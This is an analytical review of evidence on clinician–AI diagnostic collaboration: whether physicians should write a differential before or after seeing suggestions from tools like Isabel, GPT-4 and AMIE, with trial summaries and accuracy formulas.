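The argument for early support began as a criticism of older diagnostic programs, which gave suggestions only after the physician had examined the patient and typed in the findings. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested two of these programs, Iliad and Quick Medical Reference (QMR), on difficult cases based on real patients. The 216 participants each worked through nine cases, first alone and then with one of the programs. Among the 144 qualified doctors, the share of cases with the right diagnosis on their list rose from 46.4 to 50.8 percent. Among all participants, including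 72 medical students, it rose from 39.5 to 45.4 percent.

That overall gain of six points is the difference between a larger gain and a substantial loss. Participants added the right diagnosis to their list in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, about 15 percent of the 764 cases in which they had originally listed it. These losses occurred even though everyone had written a list before consulting the program. There was no comparison group, so some participants might have dropped the right diagnosis on a second look even without the program.

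Ramnarayan, Roberts and colleagues (2006), in *Assessment of the potential impact of a reminder system*, found smaller losses with an early version of Isabel. Paediatricians and medical students read short cases, recorded their diagnoses and then saw ten suggestions. Among the 52 who completed all 12 cases, the average number of cases in which they omitted an important diagnosis fell from 5.5 to 5.0. Their lists grew from an average of 3.9 diagnoses to 5.7, and irrelevant diagnoses doubled from 0.7 to 1.4. Across all attempted cases, the share of lists that included the most likely diagnosis rose from 67.5 to 74.7 percent, and nobody removed that diagnosis after listing it.

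This gain is slightly larger than the six-point gain from early support in England, but the tasks differed. Ramnarayan's participants could add a suggestion and keep everything they had already written, while the English GPs could benefit from a late list only by giving up their chosen diagnosis.

The diagnostic program Isabel had no measurable benefit in a trial in emergency departments. University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* describes the trial, which included 1,204 patients who came to four Swiss hospitals with complaints such as fainting or abdominal pain. The hospitals alternated between periods with and without the program. Physicians were to consult it after examining the patient, according to the trial description in BiotechHunter's *Digitalized Differential Diagnosis Broadening in Emergency Rooms*. Swissinfo reported problems with diagnostic quality in 18 percent of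 patients in both groups, and the researchers concluded in *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (2025) that the program had not reduced the risk. No group received suggestions before the examination, so the trial cannot show whether the timing explains the result, as supporters of earlier suggestions could argue.

### Early and late use of the same program

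Sibbald, Monteiro and colleagues (2021) compared the two timings in *Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late*. They gave 16 written cases to 190 Canadian medical students, residents and practising physicians. Everyone first wrote a differential from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. The early group then consulted Isabel before reading the rest of the case, while the late group consulted it afterwards. Both groups revised their lists after each of these two steps.

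Early use lengthened the lists more, from an average of 5.6 diagnoses to 8.0, compared with 5.3 to 6.2 for late use. But the late group finished with the right diagnosis on the list more often, in 30 percent of cases compared with 25 percent, a statistically significant difference. The study's registration, ISRCTN's *Reducing errors made by clinicians when making a diagnosis*, had listed among its questions whether early use would bring the largest improvement.

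The late group also wrote a list of diagnoses after reading the full case but before using Isabel, so readers can see how people did without the program.

| Right diagnosis on the list after reading the full case | Without Isabel | Isabel used early | Isabel used late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 13% | 24% | 26% |
| Residents | 25% | 27% | 34% |
| Practising physicians | 25% | 25% | 30% |

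Early use nearly doubled the students' success rate but apparently didn't help practising physicians, who did no better than colleagues who had read the case unaided. Most of these groups had only about 30 people, so the figures are imprecise.

The experiment counts against the claim that help is of little use once the physician has an answer. It is a weaker test of the claim that early help is valuable. Supporters expect an early list to work mainly by prompting physicians to ask questions they would otherwise have missed, which could not happen here because the cases were written vignettes. Isabel also had more information when the late group consulted it. And the late group looked at the complete case once more when making its final revision, which might have helped even without the program.

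Sibbald and colleagues think their result may differ from the English study's because their participants refined a list, while the GPs had to reach and revise a single diagnosis. That would fit the idea that sticking to a first answer does less harm when the answer is a list.

### From a long checklist to a model's ranked list

The lists that helped the English GPs were very different from a language model's usual reply. The researchers entered each patient's age, sex, history and complaint into an older program, DXplain, and two GPs checked that the results suited UK general practice. The lists averaged 17 diagnoses in random order and always included the correct diagnosis. For the consultations with actors, GPs and two diagnostic programs together produced lists of 16 to 22 diagnoses, which the software initially ordered by how common each condition is.

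A list of this kind works as a checklist that favours no diagnosis, so the physician still has to find out which condition fits the patient. A ranked list of five diagnoses, like those in Everett's trial, also presents one as the most likely. A physician who reads "1. Acute coronary syndrome" before asking the man with chest pain any questions could anchor on that diagnosis, which is what early support is supposed to prevent.

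A short list is also more likely to leave out the right diagnosis, especially when the model is given only the complaint and a few facts about the patient. In Sibbald's experiment, participants who had just consulted Isabel with only this information listed an average of eight diagnoses, and the right one was among them only 19 percent of the time. The researchers had chosen difficult cases, and a current language model might well do better, though it would have the same limited information.

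A wrong initial diagnosis can make physicians much less accurate. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* describes a simulator trial in which some physicians received a wrong diagnosis of pulmonary embolism before they began. Of these 23 physicians, 15 (65 percent) reached the right diagnosis, compared with 20 of 21 (95 percent) in the control group. Six of the other eight gave pulmonary embolism as their final diagnosis. The researchers stopped the trial early because the difference was already large, and stopping for that reason tends to exaggerate an effect. A single wrong diagnosis is also probably more misleading than a list of five, which shows the physician some alternatives.

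A rough calculation shows how much depends on this harm. Suppose that a list with the right diagnosis on it raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, as in England, and that a list without it lowers accuracy by *h* points. If a share *c* of lists include the right diagnosis, then:

average change in accuracy = 6*c* − *h*(1 − *c*)

If *h* is also 6, early lists help on average as long as more than half of them include the right diagnosis. If *h* is 30, as in the simulator trial, more than 83 percent of them must include it. The English and Greek trials don't provide a value for *h*, because all of their lists included the right diagnosis.

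Trials with language models have not yet filled the gap. The physicians in Everett's trial worked from written cases, including those who consulted GPT-4 first, and the Spanish trial of live suggestions mixed early and late support.

A physician could still ask a model for something closer to the lists that worked. As soon as the man reports chest pain, the model could list 15 or 20 possible causes in no particular order, including the rare and dangerous ones. The physician would use the list to decide what to ask and examine, write a differential, and only then ask the model for its ranked opinion. That differential would not be fully independent of the model, because the physician might overlook conditions missing from the first list. But a list of 20 causes of chest pain is much less likely to omit aortic dissection than a list of five.

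## The case for relying on the model where it is more accurate

Writing first and seeing suggestions early are both meant to improve physicians' judgement while leaving the final decision to them. A third view starts from cases in which the physician overrules a correct model. Suppose a nurse has measured the blood pressure in both arms of the man with chest pain, and the model, given the full notes, correctly ranks aortic dissection first. If the physician still diagnoses acute coronary syndrome, the man gets the wrong treatment, whether the physician reached that diagnosis before or after reading the model's list.

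On this view, whether physicians write their differential before or after consulting the model is secondary, and patients are harmed more when physicians reject correct suggestions than when they accept wrong ones. In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, physicians who started with a wrong answer still had a wrong answer after just over half of GPT-5's correct suggestions, while a physician gave up a right answer because of an incorrect suggestion only once. GPT-5 had fewer chances to mislead physicians because it was usually right, but that would be true of any good model.

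Some people go further and would take the physician out of certain decisions. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes a JAMA essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make the results worse. Two of the four have money at stake. Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

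### A chatbot that did better alone

The debate began with a trial that Goh and colleagues ran in late 2023. Fifty US physicians, 24 of them still in training, had an hour to work through up to six vignettes. All could use ordinary references such as Google, and a randomly chosen half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The vignettes described real patients and had never been released, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers during its training.

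The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, and the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. When the researchers gave the six cases to GPT-4 themselves, its median score was 92 percent, and they estimated that it did 16 points better than the physicians who had only conventional resources.

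That estimate is imprecise because GPT-4 gave only 18 answers, three for each case. The true advantage could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points. The trial may also have missed a real benefit to physicians from using GPT-4. Their odds of reaching at least a partly correct final diagnosis were 1.9 times as high with it, though the plausible range was 0.9 to 4.0.

The scoring may also have favoured the model. Only two of the rubric's 19 points were for the final diagnosis, and a blank box scored zero. The gap of 16 percentage points is about three rubric points, which a physician could lose by leaving out the opposing findings for one diagnosis and listing only half of them for another. A physician with ten minutes per case might well do that, while GPT-4 can fill in every box in seconds. Some of the gap may reflect how much the physicians wrote down rather than how well they diagnosed.

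Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting explains at least part of it. They had refined their own prompt over several attempts, while the physicians received no training, and 14 of the 50 had used ChatGPT at most once before. Physicians who used it more than once a month seemed to gain 5 points from it, while the others seemed to lose half a point, but both estimates are too uncertain to show a difference.

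Emanuel and co-authors instead blame distrust. They point to algorithm aversion, a tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that the program is more accurate. According to Medical Economics, about three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. In Goh's trial, all 22 physicians whose chat records survived had consulted the model. But they could use it however they liked, so the trial can't show whether they asked poor questions or ignored good answers.

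### What remains when prompting is easy

Prompting mattered much less in two other trials. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google language model adapted for medicine, on 302 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases as diagnostic puzzles, with enough clues for a specialist to solve them. The software already contained the case text and suggested an opening question asking for the ten most likely diagnoses and the reasons for them.

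Twenty US specialists in internal medicine took part, in ten pairs matched by experience. Both members of a pair read the same cases and, for each one, first wrote their own list of three to ten diagnoses without help. One of them, chosen at random, then revised their list with AMIE, and the other used search engines and other references.

| | Right diagnosis ranked first | Right diagnosis anywhere in the top ten |
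|---|---|---|
| Physicians before any help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Physicians after using search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Physicians after using AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE helped physicians more than search did, mainly by widening their lists of possible diagnoses. With AMIE, they added the right diagnosis in 73 cases and dropped it in 11, compared with 37 and 12 with search. But they ranked the right diagnosis first hardly more often with AMIE than with search.

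Physicians who used AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, by about seven percentage points on the top-ten measure. Differences in written reasoning can't explain this gap, because each list was scored only on whether it included the right diagnosis. The length of the lists can't explain it either. AMIE usually listed more diagnoses, but its score hardly changed when the researchers counted only as many as the physician had given. The physicians also had an advantage, since they could see the images and tables in each case and AMIE could not.

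McDuff and colleagues concluded from interviews that the physicians tended to anchor on their first, unassisted list, and that the two-stage design might have made this worse. If so, writing first led physicians to miss some correct diagnoses, but nobody in the trial consulted AMIE first, so the number is unknown. The trial by Everett and colleagues compared the two orders. Physicians who consulted GPT-4 first scored three points higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is compatible with writing first lowering scores slightly or not at all. GPT-4 alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly better than either group of physicians.

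The physicians also departed from AMIE's list because they thought some suggestions were wrong or irrelevant, and several noticed that their follow-up questions could lead AMIE to conclusions the evidence did not support. The specialists who graded the lists thought this filtering had not improved them. On a five-point scale for appropriateness, they gave AMIE's own lists an average of 4.34 and the physicians' revised lists 4.06.

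Physicians in Bentegeac's trial saw fixed suggestions that the researchers had prepared, instead of prompting the model themselves. The gap between the physicians and the model was larger in this trial. After seeing GPT-5's suggestions, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 57.5 percent of cases, compared with 77.1 percent for GPT-5 alone. Poor prompting therefore can't be the only reason that physicians do worse than the model they consult.

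A nephrologist may reject a model's correct suggestion because they know too little about the disease to see why it fits, rather than because they distrust the model. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that physicians' ability to recognise a correct suggestion now limits results more than the model's accuracy does. Evidence of the model's track record might persuade a physician who distrusts it, but one who can't tell good suggestions from bad would need either more knowledge or a rule about when to defer.

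*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team gave 227 radiologists an AI model to help them read chest X-rays. The model was more accurate than 78 percent of them on one common measure, but using it did not make them more accurate on average, because they gave its output too little weight. They benefited most from high-confidence predictions when they were unsure themselves, while low-confidence predictions made them less accurate.

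### Four zones

If the value of a physician's check depends on the case, a single rule about whether the physician or the model goes first will be wrong for some cases. A trial in which researchers planted errors in a model's output prompted Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu (2026) to develop this idea into a framework. The framework has four zones, each with its own workflow, defined by how accurate the model is relative to the physician and whether the two make mistakes on different cases.

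Suppose, as an invented example, that the model diagnoses 80 of 100 patients correctly and the physician about 60. If they mostly misdiagnose the same patients, the physician might be right about only two of the 20 that the model gets wrong. Overruling the model could correct those two diagnoses, but it could also replace up to 22 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. The physician would do better to follow the model and spend the time examining the patient more thoroughly.

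Now suppose that the model is wrong about 20 of 100 patients, and the physician is right about 15 of those 20. At least one of them is then right about 95 patients, so the physician's opinion is valuable. But only the model is right about 35 patients. A physician who never gave up a right answer, but accepted the model's correct suggestion for only half of those 35, would be right about 77 or 78 patients, fewer than the 80 the model gets right alone.

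If the physician is more accurate than the model, the same reasoning favors relying on the physician. The model is still a useful second opinion if it makes different mistakes from the physician, but otherwise it mostly adds reading time.

There is some evidence that physicians and language models fail on different cases. In a study described in Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, physicians often knew the right diagnosis when the models failed, and combinations of several physicians and several models were the most reliable. The study included more than 2,100 cases, 40,000 diagnoses and five models, according to ScienceBlog's *Human-AI Teams Make Better Medical Diagnoses*.

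That study combined separate answers by a formula, so physicians did not have to be persuaded by a model and could not be misled by one. This is a reason to keep a written draft even under the third view. Where the physician and the model make different errors, the physician's opinion is useful because it is independent, which it no longer is once the physician has read the model's list. The draft would then mainly serve to detect disagreements, which someone other than the physician, or a rule agreed in advance, could settle.

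A physician at the bedside rarely knows whether the model is more accurate than they are. Rajpurkar's X-ray model was better than most radiologists but worse than about a fifth of them, so the best workflow for the same image would depend on who was reading it. It would also depend on the kind of case. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes a proposal by Rajpurkar and a colleague to sort radiology cases by complexity and clarity. AI would handle some alone, a radiologist would handle others, and the two would share the rest. Sorting is easier for a standard X-ray than for a patient who arrives with chest pain, because the complexity of that patient's case may become clear only after the diagnosis.

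### Evidence across many studies

Few trials of language models are similar enough to combine. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten published ones that met their criteria. Only two contributed to the estimate of accuracy in diagnosis and interpretation. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right as those without, but the plausible range, from 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt.

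The average gain was clearer in two studies that used composite scores for diagnosis and management, at 4.9 percentage points, with a range of 0.7 to 9.1. Wang and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, which showed that the effect in a new setting would probably fall between a loss of 32 points and a gain of 41. In the studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always outperform it.

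Research on other kinds of AI gives more support to the third view. Emanuel and co-authors cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Working together improved the results where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own. This is what one would expect if people can't reliably tell which of the AI's answers to overrule. AHRQ warns in a brief on diagnostic safety that people are not always effective or consistent reviewers of AI output.

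Another review contradicts the claim that order is secondary. According to its abstract, which appears in HIFA's *Nature: Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health information forum, clinicians benefited more when they looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. Junior clinicians also benefited more than senior ones. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes the review as a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. The studies covered medical AI in general, and those that used one order may have differed from the others in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigns the order. But if the finding is right, supporters of the third view have their own reason to oppose writing first, since it would make physicians reject even more good advice.

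### Newer models on their own

Models have improved considerably since Goh's and McDuff's trials. Emanuel and co-authors cite a test in which OpenAI's o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60 percent of 377 difficult published cases, about twice AMIE's rate on a similar set. They compare this with 15.9 percent for 20 physicians, but that was the rate for McDuff's participants before they consulted books or the web. The same physicians reached 24.3 percent after using search. This is the fairer comparison, because physicians can look things up, and it is still far below o3's rate.

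In A2 Independent's *Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, Andrew Parsons, one of Goh's co-authors, cites an April 2026 study of o1, an earlier OpenAI model. The model was right in 78 percent of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and did better than experienced doctors at diagnosing real emergency patients. The second result matters more for everyday practice because the journal chooses its cases for their difficulty. Parsons also points out that diagnosis is only half of a doctor's job.

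For more ordinary illnesses, *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared physicians with language models on 150 primary care cases. Physicians' first choice matched the reference diagnosis in 57 percent of cases. Among four general-purpose models, Kimi reached 79 percent, Claude Opus 74, GPT 71 and Gemini 67. Reviewers assessed the models separately from the physicians, so the comparison is less exact.

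The ranking changed when the researchers also gave credit for matching a diagnosis in the reference differential. On this looser measure, the physicians scored 85 percent, behind Kimi and Opus at about 90 percent but ahead of GPT at 82 and Gemini at 79. When physicians missed the reference diagnosis, they had often chosen a reasonable alternative. A patient would therefore gain less from following the model if that alternative would have led to the same tests and treatment.

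A broader count is less favourable to the models. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a 2026 review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat people in only 33 percent of direct comparisons. They did so less often when the task was more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of those studies must have used models that are now out of date, so the figure probably understates current models' performance. But the models' age alone would not explain why they did worse on more realistic tasks.

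### Poor lists or strict marking

The usual reply to the third view is that models are good at naming a final diagnosis from a complete file but much worse at the work that comes before it. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham, using 29 vignettes from a medical manual. Each vignette revealed the case in stages, with questions on the differential, the tests, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Mass General Brigham reported that all the models reached the right final diagnosis more than 90 percent of the time once they had all the relevant information, but they often failed more than 80 percent of the questions on the differential.

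Models are weaker at differentials than at final diagnoses, but much less so than the failure rate suggests. Each differential question was a "select all that apply" list, and a model passed only if it selected every correct diagnosis and no incorrect one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 20 percent of the time (0.85¹⁰) and so fail about 80 percent of such questions. When Rao and colleagues analyzed accuracy by question type, they estimated that models did about 21 percentage points worse on differentials than on final diagnoses.

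Rao and colleagues did not test physicians, and they say their study was not designed to compare physicians with models. Physicians might also fail most questions under this marking scheme. The reply depends on a physician's differential being better than a model's, and these results can't show that.

The models tested are also no longer new. The most recent were GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, all released in 2025. Where they had a choice, the researchers kept off the settings that let a model reason through a problem before answering. Models designed for such reasoning did better overall, and newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, but the differential remained the weakest part.

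Somewhat newer models showed the same weakness on a harder task. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on 20 complex cases of blood cancer. The models started with a short description and had to request every further finding, one at a time, over three rounds. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68 percent overall. All 32 did worst on the differential, averaging 44 percent, compared with 67 percent for the diagnosis itself. Another language model marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against that of one experienced haematologist.

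The models often stopped gathering information too soon. They obtained 57 percent of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26 percent in the last, so they missed genetic results that should have guided treatment. Models that gathered more information scored higher. When a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, the diagnosis was still not fully correct by the last round in 66 percent of cases. The newest models corrected early errors much more often, and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of its eight. Like Rao's study, this one did not compare the models with physicians.

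More lenient reviewers have rated models' differentials much higher. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers read a model's comments on notes from African primary care clinics. They rated its reasoning about alternative diagnoses as strong in 83 percent of responses and found major gaps in fewer than 2 percent. However, a clinician had already recorded the patient's history, and often a diagnosis, in the notes the model read.

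This matters for nearly all the results in favour of the third view, because someone had to collect the information the model received. Goh and colleagues note that clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case in their trial. McDuff and colleagues say it would be hard to write such a concise and complete report when a patient first arrives. If the vignette about the man with chest pain includes the blood pressure in both arms, whoever took those measurements has already done the hardest part of the diagnosis. A model that receives only the first ten minutes of notes may be less accurate than the physician who is still in the room.

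Microsoft has tried to answer this objection with a system that decides what to ask and which tests to order. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), it was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on over 300 unusual and confusing cases. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports a success rate of 83 percent. Medical Economics describes an earlier test on 56 cases in which the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

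The result suggests that the poor information-gathering in Braitsch's study can be improved, since a model can apparently do much better when software organises its questions. But a simulated patient's findings are already on file, and the model only has to make the right request. A real patient may forget to mention the suitcase, and someone still has to measure blood pressure in both arms. Systems that interview patients directly could take over some of the questioning, but not the physical examination.

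The case for deferring to the model is therefore strongest once the history, examination and first tests are complete and the remaining task is to name the disease. It is weaker at the start, when the model has little information. A poor score on Rao's strict differential questions would still not rule out using a model for an early checklist. A model failed those questions if it included an extra diagnosis, but a physician with a list of 20 possible causes of chest pain can cross off one that doesn't fit.

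## A calculation of when writing first helps and when it costs

Suppose a physician and a model each diagnose the same 100 patients without knowing the other's answers. Both are right about B patients, only the model is right about M, only the physician is right about C, and both are wrong about D. The man with chest pain is one of the C patients if the physician would have diagnosed aortic dissection but the model ranks acute coronary syndrome first. If their diagnoses are reversed, he is one of the M patients.

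The physician then reads the model's answers. Let *a* be the uptake of right suggestions, as a share of the M patients, and *b* the uptake of wrong ones, as a share of the C patients. Assume for now that physicians keep any answer the model agrees with, and that patients whom both got wrong stay wrong. The number of patients with a right final diagnosis is then:

final accuracy = B + *a*M + (1 − *b*)C

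Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use the same formula in *Beyond AI advice*, but also assume that people and AI make errors independently of each other.

The clinician-first and model-first orders each have their own *a* and *b*. Writing first probably lowers both, as it seemed to in the experiments with meals and dog X-rays. If B, M and C are the same in both orders, then:

change in accuracy from writing first = (fall in *b*) × C − (fall in *a*) × M

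Writing first therefore helps when (fall in *b*) × C is greater than (fall in *a*) × M.

### Two invented examples

In both of these invented examples, writing first lowers *a* from 0.60 to 0.45 and *b* from 0.40 to 0.20. The starting values are close to those in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), where *a* was about 0.64 and *b* about 0.35.

| Patients out of 100 (invented) | Strong model | Weaker model |
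|---|---|---|
| Both right (B) | 70 | 55 |
| Only the model right (M) | 20 | 15 |
| Only the physician right (C) | 5 | 20 |
| Both wrong (D) | 5 | 10 |
| Physician right alone (B + C) | 75 | 75 |
| Model right alone (B + M) | 90 | 70 |
| Right in the end, model first | 85 | 76 |
| Right in the end, physician writes first | 83 | 77.75 |

With the strong model, a physician who reads its answers first accepts 12 of its 20 useful corrections and keeps 3 of the 5 diagnoses that only the physician had right, for a total of 70 + 12 + 3 = 85. A physician who writes first accepts 9 and keeps 4, for a total of 70 + 9 + 4 = 83. With the weaker model, reading first gives 55 + 9 + 12 = 76, and writing first gives 55 + 6.75 + 16 = 77.75.

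Writing first halves harmful switches in both examples, from 2 to 1 with the strong model and from 8 to 4 with the weaker one. But it prevents 3 useful corrections with the strong model and 2.25 with the weaker one. Researchers who counted only harmful switches would find the same 50 percent reduction with both models, and might recommend writing first even with the strong model, where it lowers total accuracy.

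With these values of *a* and *b*, writing first helps only if M is less than 1.33 times C (0.20 / 0.15). M is four times C with the strong model and three quarters of C with the weaker one.

People who would rely on the model compare the physician's judgement with the model's answers alone. A physician who always followed the model would be right about B + M patients, so the physician's judgement improves on the model only if (1 − *b*)C is greater than (1 − *a*)M. With the strong model, neither order reaches the 90 patients that the model gets right by itself. With the weaker model, both orders get more patients right than either the physician or the model working alone. This is why the four-zone framework assigns different workflows to different kinds of case.

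### How much the errors overlap

M minus C always equals the model's accuracy minus the physician's, but the ratio of M to C also depends on whether the two are wrong about the same patients. In the strong-model example, the model is wrong about only ten patients, so C can't be more than 10. If C were 10, M would be 25, or two and a half times C. So however little the errors overlapped, writing first would lower accuracy unless it reduced *b* at least two and a half times as much as *a*. As models improve, C has to shrink, which leaves fewer cases where writing first could protect a physician's right answer from a model's wrong one.

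Heavy overlap makes both M and C small, so the order matters less. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), if a person and an AI are each right 80 percent of the time, combining their answers by confidence can beat both only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.8. At that correlation, M and C would each be about three patients in 100.

Real values of M and C can fall on either side of the break-even point. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), the study that combined separate answers by formula, counted how often physicians and five models included the right diagnosis in their lists. Its figures imply that M was about 25 and C about 10 for the best model, and that M was about 15 and C about 20 for the weakest. With the invented changes in *a* and *b*, writing first would lose 1.75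 points with the best model and gain 1.75 with the weakest. All five models are now old, and a current one would probably have a larger M and a smaller C.

These figures are for lists, though. If physicians rarely drop a right diagnosis from a list, *b* is already low and writing first can't reduce it much.

Another version of the rule uses only each group's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. In the meal experiment, forcing people to think first raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. The AI was wrong 25 percent of the time. The two effects would have cancelled out if it had been wrong 5 / (5 + 19), or about 21 percent, of the time.

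On the dog X-ray findings about which radiologists usually agree, the gain was 4 points and the loss was 2. Reading first would therefore break even if the program were wrong a third of the time. Fogliato and colleagues report that it was wrong on about 6 percent of all findings. The one-third figure is very rough, because the differences between their groups were small enough to be due to chance.

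### Telling good advice from bad

A fall in both *a* and *b* can mean that physicians have become better at judging suggestions, more reluctant to accept any suggestion, or both. Berger and colleagues separate these two changes with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell two kinds of thing apart. They measure discrimination as *d′* = *z*(*a*) − *z*(*b*), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A physician who accepts right and wrong suggestions equally often has a *d′* of zero.

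In the invented examples, writing first raises *d′* from 0.51 to 0.72, so physicians become better judges of the model's advice. They also become more reluctant to take it, and this reluctance accounts for the whole loss in accuracy with the strong model. With the same *d′* but no extra reluctance, *a* would be 0.64 and *b* 0.36, and accuracy with that model would be 86 instead of 83.

Some reluctance to accept the model's suggestions is useful when the physician is more accurate than the model, but harmful when the model is more accurate. If physicians can't tell good suggestions from bad at all, *a* and *b* are equal, and the formula becomes B + C + *a*(M − C). Accuracy then rises as they accept more suggestions, as long as M is larger than C. Schoeffer et al., in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, also point out that people can become more accurate by following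 an AI more often, without getting better at spotting its errors.

Berger and colleagues' data show how much accuracy people can lose by being reluctant to accept an AI's advice. The data pool more than 41,000 yes-or-no judgements on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. M was 21 percent of cases and C was 13 percent. People accepted the AI's advice in 34 percent of the M cases and 20 percent of the C cases. The AI was right 77 percent of the time, so the formula puts people's final accuracy at about 74 percent.

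Berger and colleagues then simulated having a second person, who had not seen the AI's answer, settle each disagreement. This person sided with the AI in 71 percent of the M cases and 53 percent of the C cases. Many more of the AI's errors got through, but the formula now gives about 77 percent. They measured an average gain of 4.5 points. The procedure needs a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, which a hospital might find expensive.

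### When the assumptions fail

The formula counts every error equally, but some do much more harm than others. With the strong model, writing first prevents one harmful switch and loses three useful corrections, so it would still be worthwhile if a harmful switch did more than three times as much harm as a missed correction. This could be the case if the switches were from dissection to acute coronary syndrome, while the missed corrections involved conditions with the same treatment. With the weaker model, writing first would become harmful if a missed correction did more than 1.8 times as much harm as a harmful switch. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't consider the consequences of treatment.

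A wrong suggestion may also do less harm than the formula implies. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) point out that it can still prompt a clinician to order tests or arrange an early follow-up that helps the patient. They also object to treating advice as either accepted or rejected, since clinicians often follow only part of it.

Writing a differential may also improve the physician's own reasoning before the model influences it. Some patients would move from M to B, or from D to C. With the strong model, each move from M to B adds 0.55 to final accuracy, because a physician who writes first would otherwise have accepted the model's correction only 45 percent of the time. Each move from D to C adds 0.8. To make up the two points lost by writing first, the physician's unaided accuracy would have to rise from 75 percent to between 77.5 and 78.6 percent.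 A few minutes of extra thought might achieve that, but a physician who only typed out a diagnosis they had already reached would gain nothing.

In the model-first order, C includes patients whom the physician would have diagnosed correctly without the model. But after reading the model's list, the physician may never form that diagnosis, so *b* includes right answers that never came to mind as well as those the physician gave up. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) avoids this problem by assuming that people make their own prediction before they see the AI's, and that researchers know what that prediction was.

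Seeing suggestions early can also change the facts that the physician and the model work from. If a list prompts the physician to measure the blood pressure in both arms, and the physician then gives both readings to the model, the man with chest pain may move from D to B. In the weaker-model example, moving two of the ten D patients to B would add two points, slightly more than the 1.75 gained by writing first. Supporters of early suggestions therefore mainly hope to reduce D, while the case for writing first depends on *b* and C. An early list could also increase D if it narrowed the physician's search.

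The order can also affect patients whom both the physician and the model misdiagnose. If both diagnose a heart attack, the physician may take the agreement as confirmation and stop looking. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a pathology study, looked for this false confirmation by separating cases in which the AI's wrong output matched the user's wrong first judgement from cases in which it did not. When the two wrong answers differ, the disagreement may lead the physician to re-examine the patient and find the right diagnosis.

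A fuller formula allows for this:

final accuracy = (1 − *e*)B + *a*M + (1 − *b*)C + *r*D

Here *e* is the share of the B patients for whom the physician abandons a correct diagnosis that the model also made, and *r* is the share of the D patients whom the physician diagnoses correctly in the end. With the strong model, writing first would have no net effect if it also raised *r* by 0.4. If it lowered *r*, by making physicians more confident in a mistake they shared with the model, the result would be even worse than the simple formula implies.

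### What a trial would have to report

The share of suggestions that physicians follow reveals little by itself about how often they are right. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two thirds of the time and people who follow it two thirds of the time. These people are right every time if the suggestions they override are all wrong, but only a third of the time if the suggestions they override are all correct.

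In the clinician-first group of *From Tool to Teammate*, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians read GPT-4's reply, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. These counts don't give *a* or *b* either, because they combine cases in which GPT-4 was right with cases in which it was wrong.

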